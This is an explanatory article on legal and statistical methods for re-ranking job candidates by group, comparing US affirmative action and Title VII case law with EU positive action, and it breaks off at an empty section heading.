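# Re-ranking job candidates for fairness under US affirmative action law and EU positive action law

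## How candidate lists are re-ranked by group

Re-ranking job candidates means changing the order of a list that recruitment software has already scored, so that the list meets a second aim besides putting the highest scores first. That aim is usually representation, which means that a group such as women or members of an ethnic minority holds a chosen share of the places a recruiter looks at. Computer scientists began to publish methods for this in the late 2010s, and in 2019 LinkedIn described one that it had built into its search tool for recruiters.

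Employers in the US and the EU cannot simply adopt such a method, because discrimination law in both places forbids treating a candidate worse on the basis of race or sex. The law can also forbid a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but excludes one group far more than another. An employer may therefore face complaints from candidates at the bottom of a lopsided list if it leaves the list alone, or from candidates it moves down if it reorders the list by group. Both legal systems also allow some measures that favour a disadvantaged group, known as affirmative action in the US and positive action in the EU. How much they allow, and whether that includes re-ranking, is disputed.

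### How software arrives at an order

Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, cite one count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources and an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting. Few recruiters can read a hundred CVs with equal care, so software sorts them. A typical system extracts facts from each CV or profile, such as skills, job titles, years of experience and location, and drops people who miss a hard requirement. A statistical model then scores each remaining person using the available information, and the software lists people from the highest score to the lowest. The model gets its weights from past cases with known outcomes, such as whom recruiters contacted, whom the firm hired and how long those people stayed. The recruiter starts at the top of the list and often stops at the end of the first screen.

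A developer can leave sex and race out of the data and still get a ranking that depends on them. Names and spoken languages in a CV correlate with some migration backgrounds, as Fabris and colleagues point out, and vocal timbre in a recorded interview correlates with gender. If past recruiters passed over people with those features, a model trained on the recruiters' choices will give such candidates lower scores.

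The choice of what to predict can have the same effect. Many firms want people who stay, so they train on length of employment. But women, Black workers and disabled workers are more likely to face harassment and discrimination at work, which can shorten their stay, so a model trained this way gives lower scores to candidates who resemble them. Supervisors' ratings reflect their stereotypes. Career gaps count against a candidate, and women have more of them because they do more caregiving. Fabris and colleagues also describe more mundane causes, with a job seeker ranking lower because someone filled in her profile hastily and because the platform favours people who logged in recently.

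A lopsided list can also come from a score that works as intended. If women hold few of the jobs that provide a certain kind of experience, and that experience does help in the new job, an accurate model will put fewer women near the top. The scores alone are not enough to tell which cause produced the list, and much of the legal argument depends on the answer.

### One list of ten candidates

Suppose ten people apply for a job, six from group A and four from group B, and the recruiter sees the top five. The groups might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. The arithmetic is the same in either case, but the law sometimes differs.

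| Place (k) | By score | B candidates so far | Group minimum, 0.4k rounded down | Order under the group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (.92) | 0 | 0 | A1 |
| 2 | A2 (.90) | 0 | 0 | A2 |
| 3 | A3 (.88) | 0 | 1 | B1 |
| 4 | A4 (.86) | 0 | 1 | A3 |
| 5 | B1 (.85) | 1 | 2 | B2 |
| 6 | A5 (.83) | 1 | 2 | A4 |
| 7 | B2 (.82) | 2 | 2 | A5 |
| 8 | A6 (.80) | 2 | 3 | B3 |
| 9 | B3 (.74) | 3 | 3 | A6 |
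| 10 | B4 (.70) | 4 | 4 | B4 |

When candidates are ranked by score, four of the six A candidates and one of the four B candidates reach the recruiter's screen. The selection rate is 0.667 for A and 0.25 for B, so B's rate is 0.375 times A's.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, publishes the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The list's ratio of 0.375 is far below that threshold. However, investigators use this rule of thumb only to decide where to look, and under the same guidelines a large difference may mean nothing when it is based on small numbers, such as the ten candidates here. If five of the ten were chosen at random, group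 B would get one place or none about 26 percent of the time (66 of the 252 possible selections). An employer that ran the same software on thousands of applicants and got the same ratio would find it much harder to attribute the result to chance.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission went to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, after the Justice Department concluded in an opinion of June 9, 2026 that they were unlawful. The statute behind them has not changed. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims over unequal selection rates, and the ratio is still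 a convenient way to describe a list.

### Five ways to change the list

A group minimum sets the fewest candidates from a group that must appear in the first k places of the list, for every k. In the example, the software calculates this minimum by multiplying k by group B's share of the applicants, 0.4, and rounding down. The minimum is zero for the first one or two places, so A1 and A2 stay where they are. It is one for the first three, so B1 moves up to third and A3 takes fourth. At five places the minimum rises to two, so B2, with a score of .82, takes the last place on the recruiter's screen, and A4, with .86, drops to sixth and off the screen. Both groups now have a selection rate of one half, so the ratio is 1. The whole improvement in the ratio comes from swapping A4 for B2, whose scores differ by .04.

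With a score adjustment, the software adds points to one group's scores or rescales them, then sorts as usual. Adding .05 to every B score raises B1 to .90 and B2 to .87. The top five become A1, A2, B1, A3 and B2, if the original scores settle the tie between A2 and B1. The group minimum produces the same five in the same order. Any bonus of more than .04 and less than .14 would select these five people. *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes bonus points, which an institution applies when it scores candidates, from quotas, which it applies when it chooses among them. A4 loses the place either way, but the distinction matters legally because of a US statute on test scores.

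A tie-break is milder because the software prefers a B candidate only over an A candidate with an equal or nearly equal score. If "nearly equal" means a gap of at most .01, B1 moves ahead of A4 and B2 moves ahead of A5. The recruiter sees the same five people as before, with B1 fourth instead of fifth. On a screen with six places, B2 would replace A5. The result depends heavily on the margin. At .04, the tie-break produces the same top five as the group minimum, in the same order, and A4 is out again. Whether .04 is a real difference depends on how precise the scores are. If the model is typically off by .05 in either direction, A4 and B2 may well be tied for an employer's purposes, but they are not if the model is far more accurate than that.

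Model replacement changes the model that produces the scores. A developer might stop training on length of employment, drop career gaps as an input, or build several models and, among those that predict job performance about equally well, keep the one with the smallest difference between groups. The developer needs to know people's groups to measure that difference during development, but once the new model is in use, the software ignores group and applies the same formula to every candidate. B2 may or may not overtake A4 under the new scores. The EEOC guidelines encourage this approach, since under them a firm with two selection procedures of substantially equal validity should use the one with less adverse impact.

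Wider recruitment changes who applies without changing the scores or the order. An employer can advertise on more platforms or reword an advertisement. Fabris and colleagues report that stereotypically male wording makes a post less attractive to women, and that advertising systems which optimise for clicks can skew an audience by gender and race even when the advertiser chose neutral settings. More strong B applicants would mean more B names in the top five, but the ratio of selection rates might still get worse, because each new B applicant who misses the top five lowers the group's selection rate. Under the guidelines, a gap might not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

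| Method | Top five, in order | Ratio of selection rates | Does the software use a candidate's group when it sorts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | A1, A2, A3, A4, B1 | 0.375 | No |
| Group minimum (0.4k, rounded down) | A1, A2, B1, A3, B2 | 1 | Yes |
| Score adjustment (+.05 for B) | A1, A2, B1, A3, B2 | 1 | Yes |
| Tie-break (gaps up to .01) | A1, A2, A3, B1, A4 | 0.375 | Yes, for near-ties |
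| Model replacement | Depends on the new scores | Depends on the new scores | No, though the developer uses group data beforehand |
| Wider recruitment | Depends on who applies | Depends on who applies | No |

### Two published algorithms

The original top five include one candidate from group B, which is below the group minimum of two, but they pass a well-known statistical test.

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, start from the observation that a fair process will sometimes turn out an uneven list by chance. They imagine filling each place by the toss of a weighted coin, which gives the place to the protected group with probability p, the target share. If the first k places hold x protected candidates, the chance of getting x or fewer is the binomial sum

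$$F(x; k, p) = \sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

The first k places pass if this chance is greater than a chosen significance level, α. The whole list passes only if the first k places pass for every k.

With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the original top five pass the test. The first four places hold no B candidate, and the chance of that under the coin toss is 0.6⁴, or 0.130. The first five hold one, and the chance of one or none is 0.078 + 0.259 = 0.337. Both chances are above α. If B1 had been sixth, the first five places would have held no B candidate, with a chance of 0.078, and the list would have failed. The FA\*IR algorithm moves a protected candidate up only when the next place would otherwise fail the test, so with these settings it would leave the model's list unchanged. With p = 0.5, the list fails at the fourth place, where the chance is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The algorithm would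 then move B1 from fifth to fourth, and the recruiter would still see the same five people.

So one list is fair by one rule and unfair by another, although both rules start from the same 40 percent target. They differ in how large a shortfall they allow for chance. The binomial test allows a large shortfall on a short list and gets stricter as the list gets longer. For p = 0.4, it requires two protected candidates in the first nine places and three in the first twelve. Zehlike and colleagues applied the test to search results from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. The results for copywriters failed because the first woman came seventh. The results for economists also failed because, although a woman came first, the next nine candidates were men.

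Testing a list at every depth gives a fair list many chances to fail. Zehlike and colleagues compensate by lowering α, for instance to 0.0222 for a list of 100 places with p = 0.4. They find no value of α that gives the intended error rate for short lists with low targets, such as a list of 40 places with p = 0.4. Lowering α makes the test easier to pass, so the example list would still pass after the correction.

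Two features of their method bear on the law. First, it keeps track of individuals by preserving the order within each group and calculating the size of the loss for anyone who ends up below a lower-scoring candidate. In the group minimum's list, the loss is .04 for A4 and .03 for A3, who now stands below B1. Second, the method does not establish whether the original gap had a good reason. The user is supposed to supply p from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, and to know already that the ranking rests on "unreasonable or inappropriate grounds", which an employer may find hard to know and harder to prove.

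LinkedIn's system, described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), gives each group a target share p. Among the first k places, the group's count must lie between a minimum of pk rounded down and a maximum of pk rounded up. The system does not use a statistical test. Its simplest algorithm fills the list from the top. At each place, if any groups are about to fall below their minimum, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

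With targets of 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B, the top five are A1, A2, B1, A3, B2, the same as under the group minimum. The two rules differ when B candidates score well, because the group minimum protects only B, while LinkedIn's rule also sets a minimum for A. With two groups, a minimum for A is also a maximum for B. If B candidates had the two highest scores, the lower-scoring of them would be ranked third, because LinkedIn's rule would allow only one B candidate in the first two places. If group B is women, a woman could therefore lose a place because of a rule her employer adopted to help women. With four or more groups, the simple algorithm can also fail to meet a group's minimum, and Geyik and colleagues offer variants that give priority to the groups whose minimums must be met soonest.

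LinkedIn's framework measures the imbalance in a list by skew, the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. Group B's skew in the original top five is ln(0.2/0.4), about −0.69, and re-ranking brings it to zero. Both the measure and the algorithm depend on the target, which can come from any source, such as a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. In one of the paper's examples, the qualified candidates are 32,000 men and 48,000 women, so the target for women is 60 percent, and whoever defines "qualified" effectively sets that target. The paper reports that the results of live testing led LinkedIn to release the system to all users of LinkedIn Recruiter.

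### The legal terms, and whom the laws bind

In the ten-candidate example, A4's complaint about the re-ranked list is what a US lawyer would call disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination). B2's complaint about the original list is one of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens one group more and lacks sufficient justification. To bring a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must first show that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. In *A Labor Day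 Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, reduces the inquiry to whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An employer that can show that its device does so can lawfully keep a ranking with a ratio of 0.375.

In EU law, direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment in US law. Indirect discrimination roughly corresponds to disparate impact. It occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. EU law has no four-fifths rule.

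In the US, affirmative action covers measures that take race or sex into account to improve a group's opportunities. In the EU, positive action covers measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. Computer scientists use both terms freely. Mathioudakis and colleagues write that corrections to a top-k selection are usually called one or the other, and Zehlike and colleagues present their algorithm as a way to implement a positive action policy. Legally, a measure that counts as affirmative or positive action must meet the conditions for such action, and some lawyers argue that certain corrections to a ranking are neither.

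The main US statute is Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids employment discrimination. It binds employment agencies, unions, and private and public employers with at least 15 employees. A federal statute on contracts, 42 U.S.C. § 1981, forbids race discrimination by employers of any size. The Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, binds only government bodies, such as city police departments. Executive Order 11246 also required federal contractors to practise affirmative action for women and minorities until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the rules under the order, effective October 26, 2026. Contractors remain subject to Title VII, § 1981 and state and local law, as Duane Morris notes in *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting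 Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements* (2026). The EEOC has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which interpreted Title VII but were not part of it.

In the EU, separate directives cover race, sex and several other grounds. Member states must write these directives into national law, which binds both public and private employers. A candidate for a public-sector job can sometimes rely on a directive itself if the state has failed to implement it properly.

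The liability of companies that sell ranking software is less clear. They do not hire the candidates, so the employer is the obvious defendant in both the US and the EU. But Title VII also covers employment agencies and employers' agents, and in 2024 a federal court in California let a case against the software company Workday go forward on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that supply recruitment systems.

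## The 2023 US decision on college admissions and its reach into hiring

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA), decided on June 29, 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled that Harvard College and the University of North Carolina (UNC) had broken the law by favouring some applicants on the basis of race. The laws the Court applied do not govern most private hiring, but lawyers who argue about re-ranking still cite the case because the Court explained at length what it found wrong with letting race affect who gets a limited number of places.

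### Fixed points and individual review before 2023

The Court applies strict scrutiny to any government use of race. The government must show that it has a compelling interest, meaning a goal important enough to justify classifying people by race, and that its use of race closely fits that goal. Few racial classifications pass. University admissions were an exception for decades. *Race-Conscious Admissions and Equal Protection in Higher Education* (Anderson, 2024), a report for Congress, traces the history of that exception.

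The exception began in 1978 with *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke*. A medical school had set aside 16 of its 100 places for disadvantaged applicants and considered only minority students for them. The justices split several ways, and the school lost. Justice Powell, writing for himself, said that a university could not aim for a specified percentage of students from a racial group or use race to make up for discrimination in society at large. But it could seek a diverse student body to promote the exchange of ideas, and count race as one consideration among many.

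In 2003 a majority adopted Powell's view and applied it to two policies at the University of Michigan. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* the Court struck down the undergraduate policy, which automatically gave every applicant from an under-represented minority 20 points, a fifth of the total that guaranteed admission. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* it upheld the law school's policy, under which staff read each file as a whole and could treat race as a "plus" with no set value. Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Grutter* also repeated the ban on quotas, which she defined as a fixed number or proportion of places that an institution reserves for certain groups, so that their members are not compared with everyone else.

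A score adjustment gives candidates an automatic bonus based on their group, as Michigan did in Gratz. Adding .05 to every B candidate's score is a smaller bonus than Michigan's, since it is about 6 percent of the .87 needed to reach the recruiter's screen. But Anderson attributes the Gratz result to the policy's rigidity, and a small automatic bonus is as rigid as a large one. A group minimum looks more like O'Connor's quota. The software must put a B candidate in third place on the ten-candidate list, so it compares only B1, B2, B3 and B4 and passes over A3, who has a higher score than any of them.

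A more elaborate formula would probably not have helped. Even if the bonus depended on the rest of the file, the software would still fix in advance how much group membership counts for anyone with a given file. The Court's restrictions on the form of a preference were the law for twenty years, although they are open to objection. Michigan's law school staff arguably gave race a weight too, since a statistician could estimate from their decisions how much it raised an applicant's chances. The legal scholars Salib and Krishnamurthi, whom Anderson cites, called the restrictions "mysterious—arguably incoherent". The Court also never accepted diversity as a compelling interest outside education, so it is doubtful that a public employer could have defended re-ranking by race on diversity grounds even before SFFA.

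### What Harvard and UNC did

Neither university used fixed points. Hagani's *From Campus to Corporate* describes Harvard's process as a series of steps. A first reader scored each application, and a regional subcommittee then reviewed it and made a recommendation to the full admissions committee. Staff could consider race in the first scores and again in committee. The full committee checked that minority admissions had not fallen dramatically, and drew up a provisional list. For the final cut, which Harvard called the "lop", it considered only an applicant's family ties to Harvard, recruitment as an athlete, financial need and race.

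At UNC, the readers who rated each application had to consider race, and a committee at a later stage was allowed to. Harvard and UNC both used race as a plus factor for borderline applicants, according to the law firm Crowell. Students for Fair Admissions sued both universities in 2014, and the trial courts upheld both universities' approaches under the precedents then in force.

Harvard's final cut is the closest thing in the case to re-ranking, because staff had already rated the applicants and then changed the outcome with group shares in mind. A tie-break is narrower, but it also decides borderline cases, and using race in such cases did not make either university's admissions program lawful.

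Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that UNC had violated the Equal Protection Clause, which applies to it as a public university. Harvard is private but accepts federal money, so it is subject to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids race discrimination in federally funded programmes. When a federally funded institution discriminates in a way that would violate the Clause, the Court treats that as a violation of Title VI, so Harvard lost for the same reasons as UNC.

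### The Court's objections, applied to a ranking

The universities said they wanted to train leaders, expose students to different viewpoints and foster understanding between races. Roberts called these goals worthy but too vague for a court to measure. The same objection could apply to an employer with a group minimum, even though "two of the top five" is itself easy to measure. If the employer wants two B candidates on the screen because mixed teams work better, a court would still have to measure whether they do, and by how much. If the employer wants the number for its own sake, it is engaged in racial balancing, which Powell had called invalid on its face. Roberts made a similar complaint about the universities, whose rates of minority admission had stayed much the same from year to year.

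A score adjustment can be easier to defend if the employer has good evidence that its model underrates B candidates by .05. The employer's goal is then an accurate score, and a statistician can check whether the adjustment achieves it. Some lawyers argue that such a correction is not a preference, but SFFA did not address this dispute.

Roberts also objected to the racial categories. "Asian" covered both East and South Asians, so a university could overlook a shortage of South Asian students as long as it admitted enough East Asians, and applicants from the Middle East seemed to have no category. Group minimums and score adjustments both require a label for each candidate, so an employer that uses the same broad labels has the same problem. Finer labels can widen the score gap between a candidate who loses a place and the one who gains it. Suppose B1 and B2 are East Asian, B3 and B4 are South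 Asian, and each pair has its own minimum of 0.2k, rounded down. The top five must now include someone from each pair, so B3, with .74, replaces B2, with .82. A4 then loses a place to someone who scored .12 lower, instead of .04 lower. A rule that favours women avoids most of the difficulty with categories.

The objection that applies most directly to re-ranking is that it harms the applicants who lose places. Under Grutter, a university could treat race as a plus as long as doing so did not unduly harm anyone. Roberts replied that admissions are "zero-sum" because places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for the rest. He relied on a lower court's finding that Harvard had admitted fewer Asian Americans because it considered race. B2's gain is likewise A4's loss under either a group minimum or a score adjustment. This is also easier to prove than it was at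 Harvard, because A4's lawyer can have the software run once with the re-ranking step and once without it. An employer could reply that sixth place is not a rejection, since a recruiter can scroll down, but the strength of that reply depends on how often recruiters do so.

Re-ranking less clearly involves stereotyping. Roberts faulted the universities for assuming that students of one race think alike, which he saw as implicit in admitting minority students for their viewpoints. A group minimum doesn't require that assumption, though an employer could bring it in by defending the minimum on the grounds that, for example, B candidates will understand B customers. A uniform score adjustment does generalise, but about the model's errors rather than how people think. Adding .05 to all four B scores treats the candidates as equally underrated, when the model may have scored B1 correctly and B4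 far too low.

Finally, Roberts objected that the universities had no plan to stop. O'Connor had written in 2003 that racial preferences should be unnecessary in 25 years, and 20 years later neither university could name a date or a benchmark. Re-ranking software likewise runs until someone turns it off. A group minimum stops changing the list once the scores alone put enough B candidates near the top, but that end point is a racial share, so an employer that cited it would face the problem of racial balancing again. A fixed score adjustment has no such end point and would keep adding .05 even if B candidates came to lead the list. An employer could set an expiry date and review the rule every year, which would answer this objection but not the others.

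The Court did name two interests that it regards as compelling and measurable: preventing racial violence in prisons and remedying the effects of an institution's own past discrimination. The universities had not claimed to be doing either. A police department with a documented history of rejecting Black applicants could use the second interest to argue for re-ranking, but its rule would still have to fit the past wrong closely. Discrimination in society at large would not support this argument. Anderson considers it unclear whether a university could win by citing its own past discrimination.

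### What applicants write about race

Roberts wrote that nothing in the opinion stopped a university from still "considering an applicant's discussion of how race affected his or her life". The university must treat the applicant as an individual, and any credit must relate to a quality of that person, such as courage or an ability to lead. He warned universities against using essays to bring back the system the Court had just struck down.

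This matters for recruitment software that scores cover letters and free-text answers. Suppose B2 writes that she faced racist abuse in an earlier job and set up a support network for her colleagues. The software can give her credit for organising the network, provided that A5 would get the same credit for organising a similar one for injured veterans. If it instead raises her score because her story indicates her race, it is indirectly applying a racial bonus.

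A score does not show which of these has happened, particularly when a model has learned its weights from thousands of past letters. A developer could find out by editing the letters and rescoring them. Changing the writer's race but keeping the network should leave the score the same, and removing the network but keeping the writer's race should remove the extra credit. The same test would catch a model that marks people down for mentioning race, which is at least as likely if past recruiters disliked such letters.

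Reading letters this way will not produce a chosen group share, because a B candidate who doesn't write about race gets no benefit. Salib and Krishnamurthi think universities may still be able to keep a racially diverse student body by relying on essays and on characteristics that correlate with race. Vu, in *The Future of Employment Discrimination and Diverse Workplaces*, finds the exception morally worrying because race then counts only if applicants make the case for it themselves.

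### Which employers the ruling reaches

Strict scrutiny applies to public employment as well as to college admissions. The Court declined to rule on military academies, which may have distinct interests, so a public employer can still argue that its work is different, but it would have to show why.

The Equal Protection Clause does not apply to private employers, even if they accept federal money. That money can bring them under Title VI, as it did Harvard, but Title VI covers employment practices only where a main purpose of the money is to provide jobs. Title VII governs most private hiring, and the Court did not apply it in SFFA.

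In a concurrence that Justice Thomas joined, Justice Gorsuch argued that Title VI and Title VII are parts of one Act, use essentially the same terms, and should mean the same thing. He had pressed the point at oral argument, as Reason's *Neil Gorsuch's LGBT Decision May Doom Affirmative Action in the Supreme Court* recounts. When the government's lawyer, Elizabeth Prelogar, called the word "discrimination" in Title VI ambiguous, he answered that the Court had not found it ambiguous in *Bostock v. Clayton County*. In that 2020 case, Gorsuch had written for the Court that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. A writer at Balkinization (2020), a legal blog, predicted the month after that decision that his reasoning would lay the groundwork for ending affirmative action in employment too.

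Under Bostock, a court asks whether the employer would have treated the same person differently if that person's sex had been different. With a group minimum, if A4's score stayed at .86 and only the group label changed from A to B, A4 would be a B candidate who scores higher than B1, and the software would move A4 up to third place or better. A4 therefore missed the recruiter's screen because of group membership. The employer's good motive does not change this result.

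Gorsuch's opponents reply that only two justices signed his opinion. The majority did not interpret the words of Title VI. It assumed the link with the Equal Protection Clause because no party had asked it to reconsider, as Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*. The Court also did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, its two main precedents on voluntary affirmative action under Title VII. Charlotte Burrows, then chair of the EEOC, said on the day of the ruling that it did not address employers' efforts to build diverse workforces. Colorado's attorney general took a similar view in an October 2023 opinion, which the legal site Ezel summarises as treating *Weber* and *Johnson* as good law.

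The opponents are right that lower courts must follow Weber and Johnson until the Supreme Court overrules them. But this protects an employer that re-ranks for diversity less than it may seem to. On the day of the ruling, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) agreed that it formally changed nothing for employers, but added that existing law already restricted race-based decisions, even in pursuit of diversity. Employers, unlike universities, had no recognised diversity defence before the ruling. The Court has also kept reading Title VII as a protection for individuals. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it unanimously refused to put an extra burden on plaintiffs from majority groups, because Congress had protected every "individual" alike. *Is DEI DOA?* (Turley, 2025) quotes the passage. So if group A is the majority, A4 can sue on the same terms as B2.

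SFFA gives little guidance on methods that ignore group membership when they sort candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* notes that Harvard and UNC did not dispute using race in their decisions, so the Court did not need to say when a decision counts as race-based. Model replacement raises that question because the developer considers race only when choosing a model. A pending case on race-neutral admissions may bear on it. Wider recruitment is safer because the objection to zero-sum selection does not apply to an advertisement that anyone can answer.

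### Re-ranking by sex

If group B is women, the constitutional test is easier to pass. In his concurrence, Gorsuch lists strict scrutiny for race, colour and national origin, and intermediate scrutiny for sex. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important objective, and its classification by sex must be substantially related to that objective. A police department could therefore have a better constitutional defence for a group minimum that favours women than for the same minimum favouring Black applicants, even though the Equal Protection Clause was written to address the country's history of racial discrimination.

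The lower level of scrutiny for sex classifications matters only to public employers, who, like private employers, must also comply with Title VII. Title VII forbids race and sex discrimination in the same sentence, and the Bostock test gives the same result for A4 whether or not the groups are racial. SFFA's focus on race therefore does not mean that re-ranking by sex is safe.

### The 2026 voting cases

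The Court returned to the use of race in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on April 29, 2026. The case concerned Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which lets voters challenge an electoral map that dilutes a minority's votes. Congress amended the section in 1982 so that voters could win by showing a discriminatory result, without proving intent. Lower courts had found that a Louisiana map with one majority-Black district probably violated Section 2, and the state drew a second such district to comply. Non-Black voters then sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the Court held that the second district was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander because, on the Court's new reading, Section 2 had not required it.

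That new reading makes Section 2 claims much harder to win. Challengers must draw an alternative map without using race as a criterion, and it must serve all the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones, "just as well" as the state's own map. To prove that voting is racially polarised, they must separate the effect of race from the effect of party. The majority wanted courts to focus on present-day intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had turned the effects test Congress ordered into a purpose test.

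Five weeks later the Court applied Callais to Alabama. A lower court had blocked the state's 2023 congressional map, which had one majority-Black district, after finding that it violated Section 2 and that the state had intentionally discriminated. The Supreme Court's majority suspended that ruling in its June 2 order in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), which let Alabama use the map during its appeal. The order opens by describing Callais as resolving a tension between vote-dilution claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The image comes from a lone 1896 dissent against racial segregation, and Banks and colleagues write that a majority of the Court had never before used the phrase with approval. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented, mainly on the evidence that Alabama had intentionally discriminated.

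Neither case is about jobs, and neither changes Title VII. The Alabama order is a weak precedent because it is unsigned, provisional and four pages long, and the phrase appears in a description of another case. Banks and colleagues accept that Callais did not change employment law, but they think its reasoning could spread there. Disparate impact law gives employers a reason to look at racial outcomes and change a practice that produces a large gap. If the Constitution bars the government from pushing anyone to act on race, that part of Title VII may be at risk, and private employers could lose one of their main legal reasons for correcting a racially unbalanced list. The Justice Department already made a similar argument in its June 2026 opinion on the EEOC guidelines, though the opinion does not bind the courts.

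Banks and colleagues describe an employer that tests a screening model, finds that it selects white applicants far more often than Black applicants, and switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They warn that a court could treat the switch as racial discrimination, although they think it should not. The loss of accuracy makes the switch harder to defend. An employer that chooses between two equally accurate models and picks the one with the smaller gap can argue that no candidate was entitled to be screened by the other, and Callais does not clearly contradict this argument.

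The Court could also apply the rules on alternative maps from Callais to disparate impact cases. A plaintiff's less unequal alternative would then have to serve all the employer's legitimate aims just as well, and the plaintiff's expert could not use race in designing it. A less unequal model can often match the accuracy of the employer's model. The ban on using race would be a bigger obstacle for plaintiffs, because experts usually find a less unequal model by building many and comparing their racial gaps.

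There are reasons to doubt that the Court will go that far with Title VII. Banks and colleagues argue that Section 2 was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to pay attention to racial effects, so disparate impact rules elsewhere should be even more vulnerable. This seems too pessimistic for Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and set out what each side must prove, which leaves less room to turn it into a test of intent. The majority in Callais also tied its reading of Section 2 to the Fifteenth Amendment, which concerns the right to vote and which the Court reads as a ban on intentional discrimination. Title VII's rules for private employers rest mainly on Congress's power to regulate commerce, which has no such limit. A challenge to those rules would have to rely on the equal protection argument alone, and the Court has not yet ruled on it.

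## The US view that re-ranking by race or sex is unlawful discrimination

Opponents of re-ranking by race or sex think Title VII has always forbidden it, so their argument does not depend on the Supreme Court extending its admissions or voting decisions to private employers. Since 2025, the Justice Department and the EEOC have both applied this reading of Title VII to interview shortlists. On this view, an employer that moves A4 off the recruiter's screen to make room for B2 has discriminated against A4. Wanting a balanced list does not excuse the move, and fear that B2 will sue excuses it only if the employer has strong evidence that B2 would win.

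### What the statute forbids

The main prohibitions are in section 703 of the Civil Rights Act, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. Section 703(a)(1) makes it unlawful to refuse to hire "any individual", or to discriminate against that person in the terms, conditions or privileges of employment, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Opponents of re-ranking emphasize the word "individual". On their reading, an employer cannot answer A4 by showing that both groups had a selection rate of one half, because the complaint concerns A4's own treatment rather than group A's rate.

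Section 703(a)(2) fits re-ranking software even better, because it forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants because of race or sex in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities". A group minimum uses candidates' group labels to decide who appears on the screen. Because the statute says "tend to", A4 arguably need not prove that a place on the screen would have led to the job.

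Job platforms may face a stricter rule. Section 703(b) forbids employment agencies to classify people or refer them for jobs on the basis of race or sex, and that clause does not mention lost opportunities. If a court treated a platform as an employment agency, the platform could be liable for sorting candidates by group even if the same candidates stayed on the screen.

An employer might argue that A4's own score was partly to blame, since A1, A2 and A3 all scored higher. Congress addressed such arguments in 1991 by adding section 703(m), which lets a plaintiff win by showing that race or sex was "a motivating factor" for an employment practice, "even though other factors also motivated the practice". Tie-breaks meet this test even when scores determine nearly all of the list. On a screen with six places, a tie-break of .01 gives the last place to B2 instead of A5 because of group membership.

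A4's claim may not be worth much money, though. Under another section of Title VII, an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway owes no damages and does not have to hire the plaintiff, although a court can still order it to stop the practice. If the firm hired A1, who ranked first in both versions of the list, it could probably prove that it would have rejected A4 even without the re-ranking.

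Opponents also point to the exceptions in section 703. Employers may choose by sex, religion or national origin where the job requires it, but Congress left race out of that exception. Businesses on or near Indian reservations may openly prefer Native Americans who live there. Opponents argue that Congress would have written a similar exception for employers with unbalanced candidate lists if it had wanted one. Section 703(k) also bars employers from using business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

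An employer with a 40 percent target cannot argue that Title VII required the target to correct an imbalance. Under section 703(j), nothing in Title VII requires preferential treatment because a group's share of a workforce, or of an agency's referrals, differs from its share of the population or the available workers. But section 703(j) does not prohibit such treatment either. In *Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court pointed out that Congress had written "require" and not "require or permit". Opponents of re-ranking must therefore rely on section 703(a) for the ban.

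### Whether a lost place is enough harm

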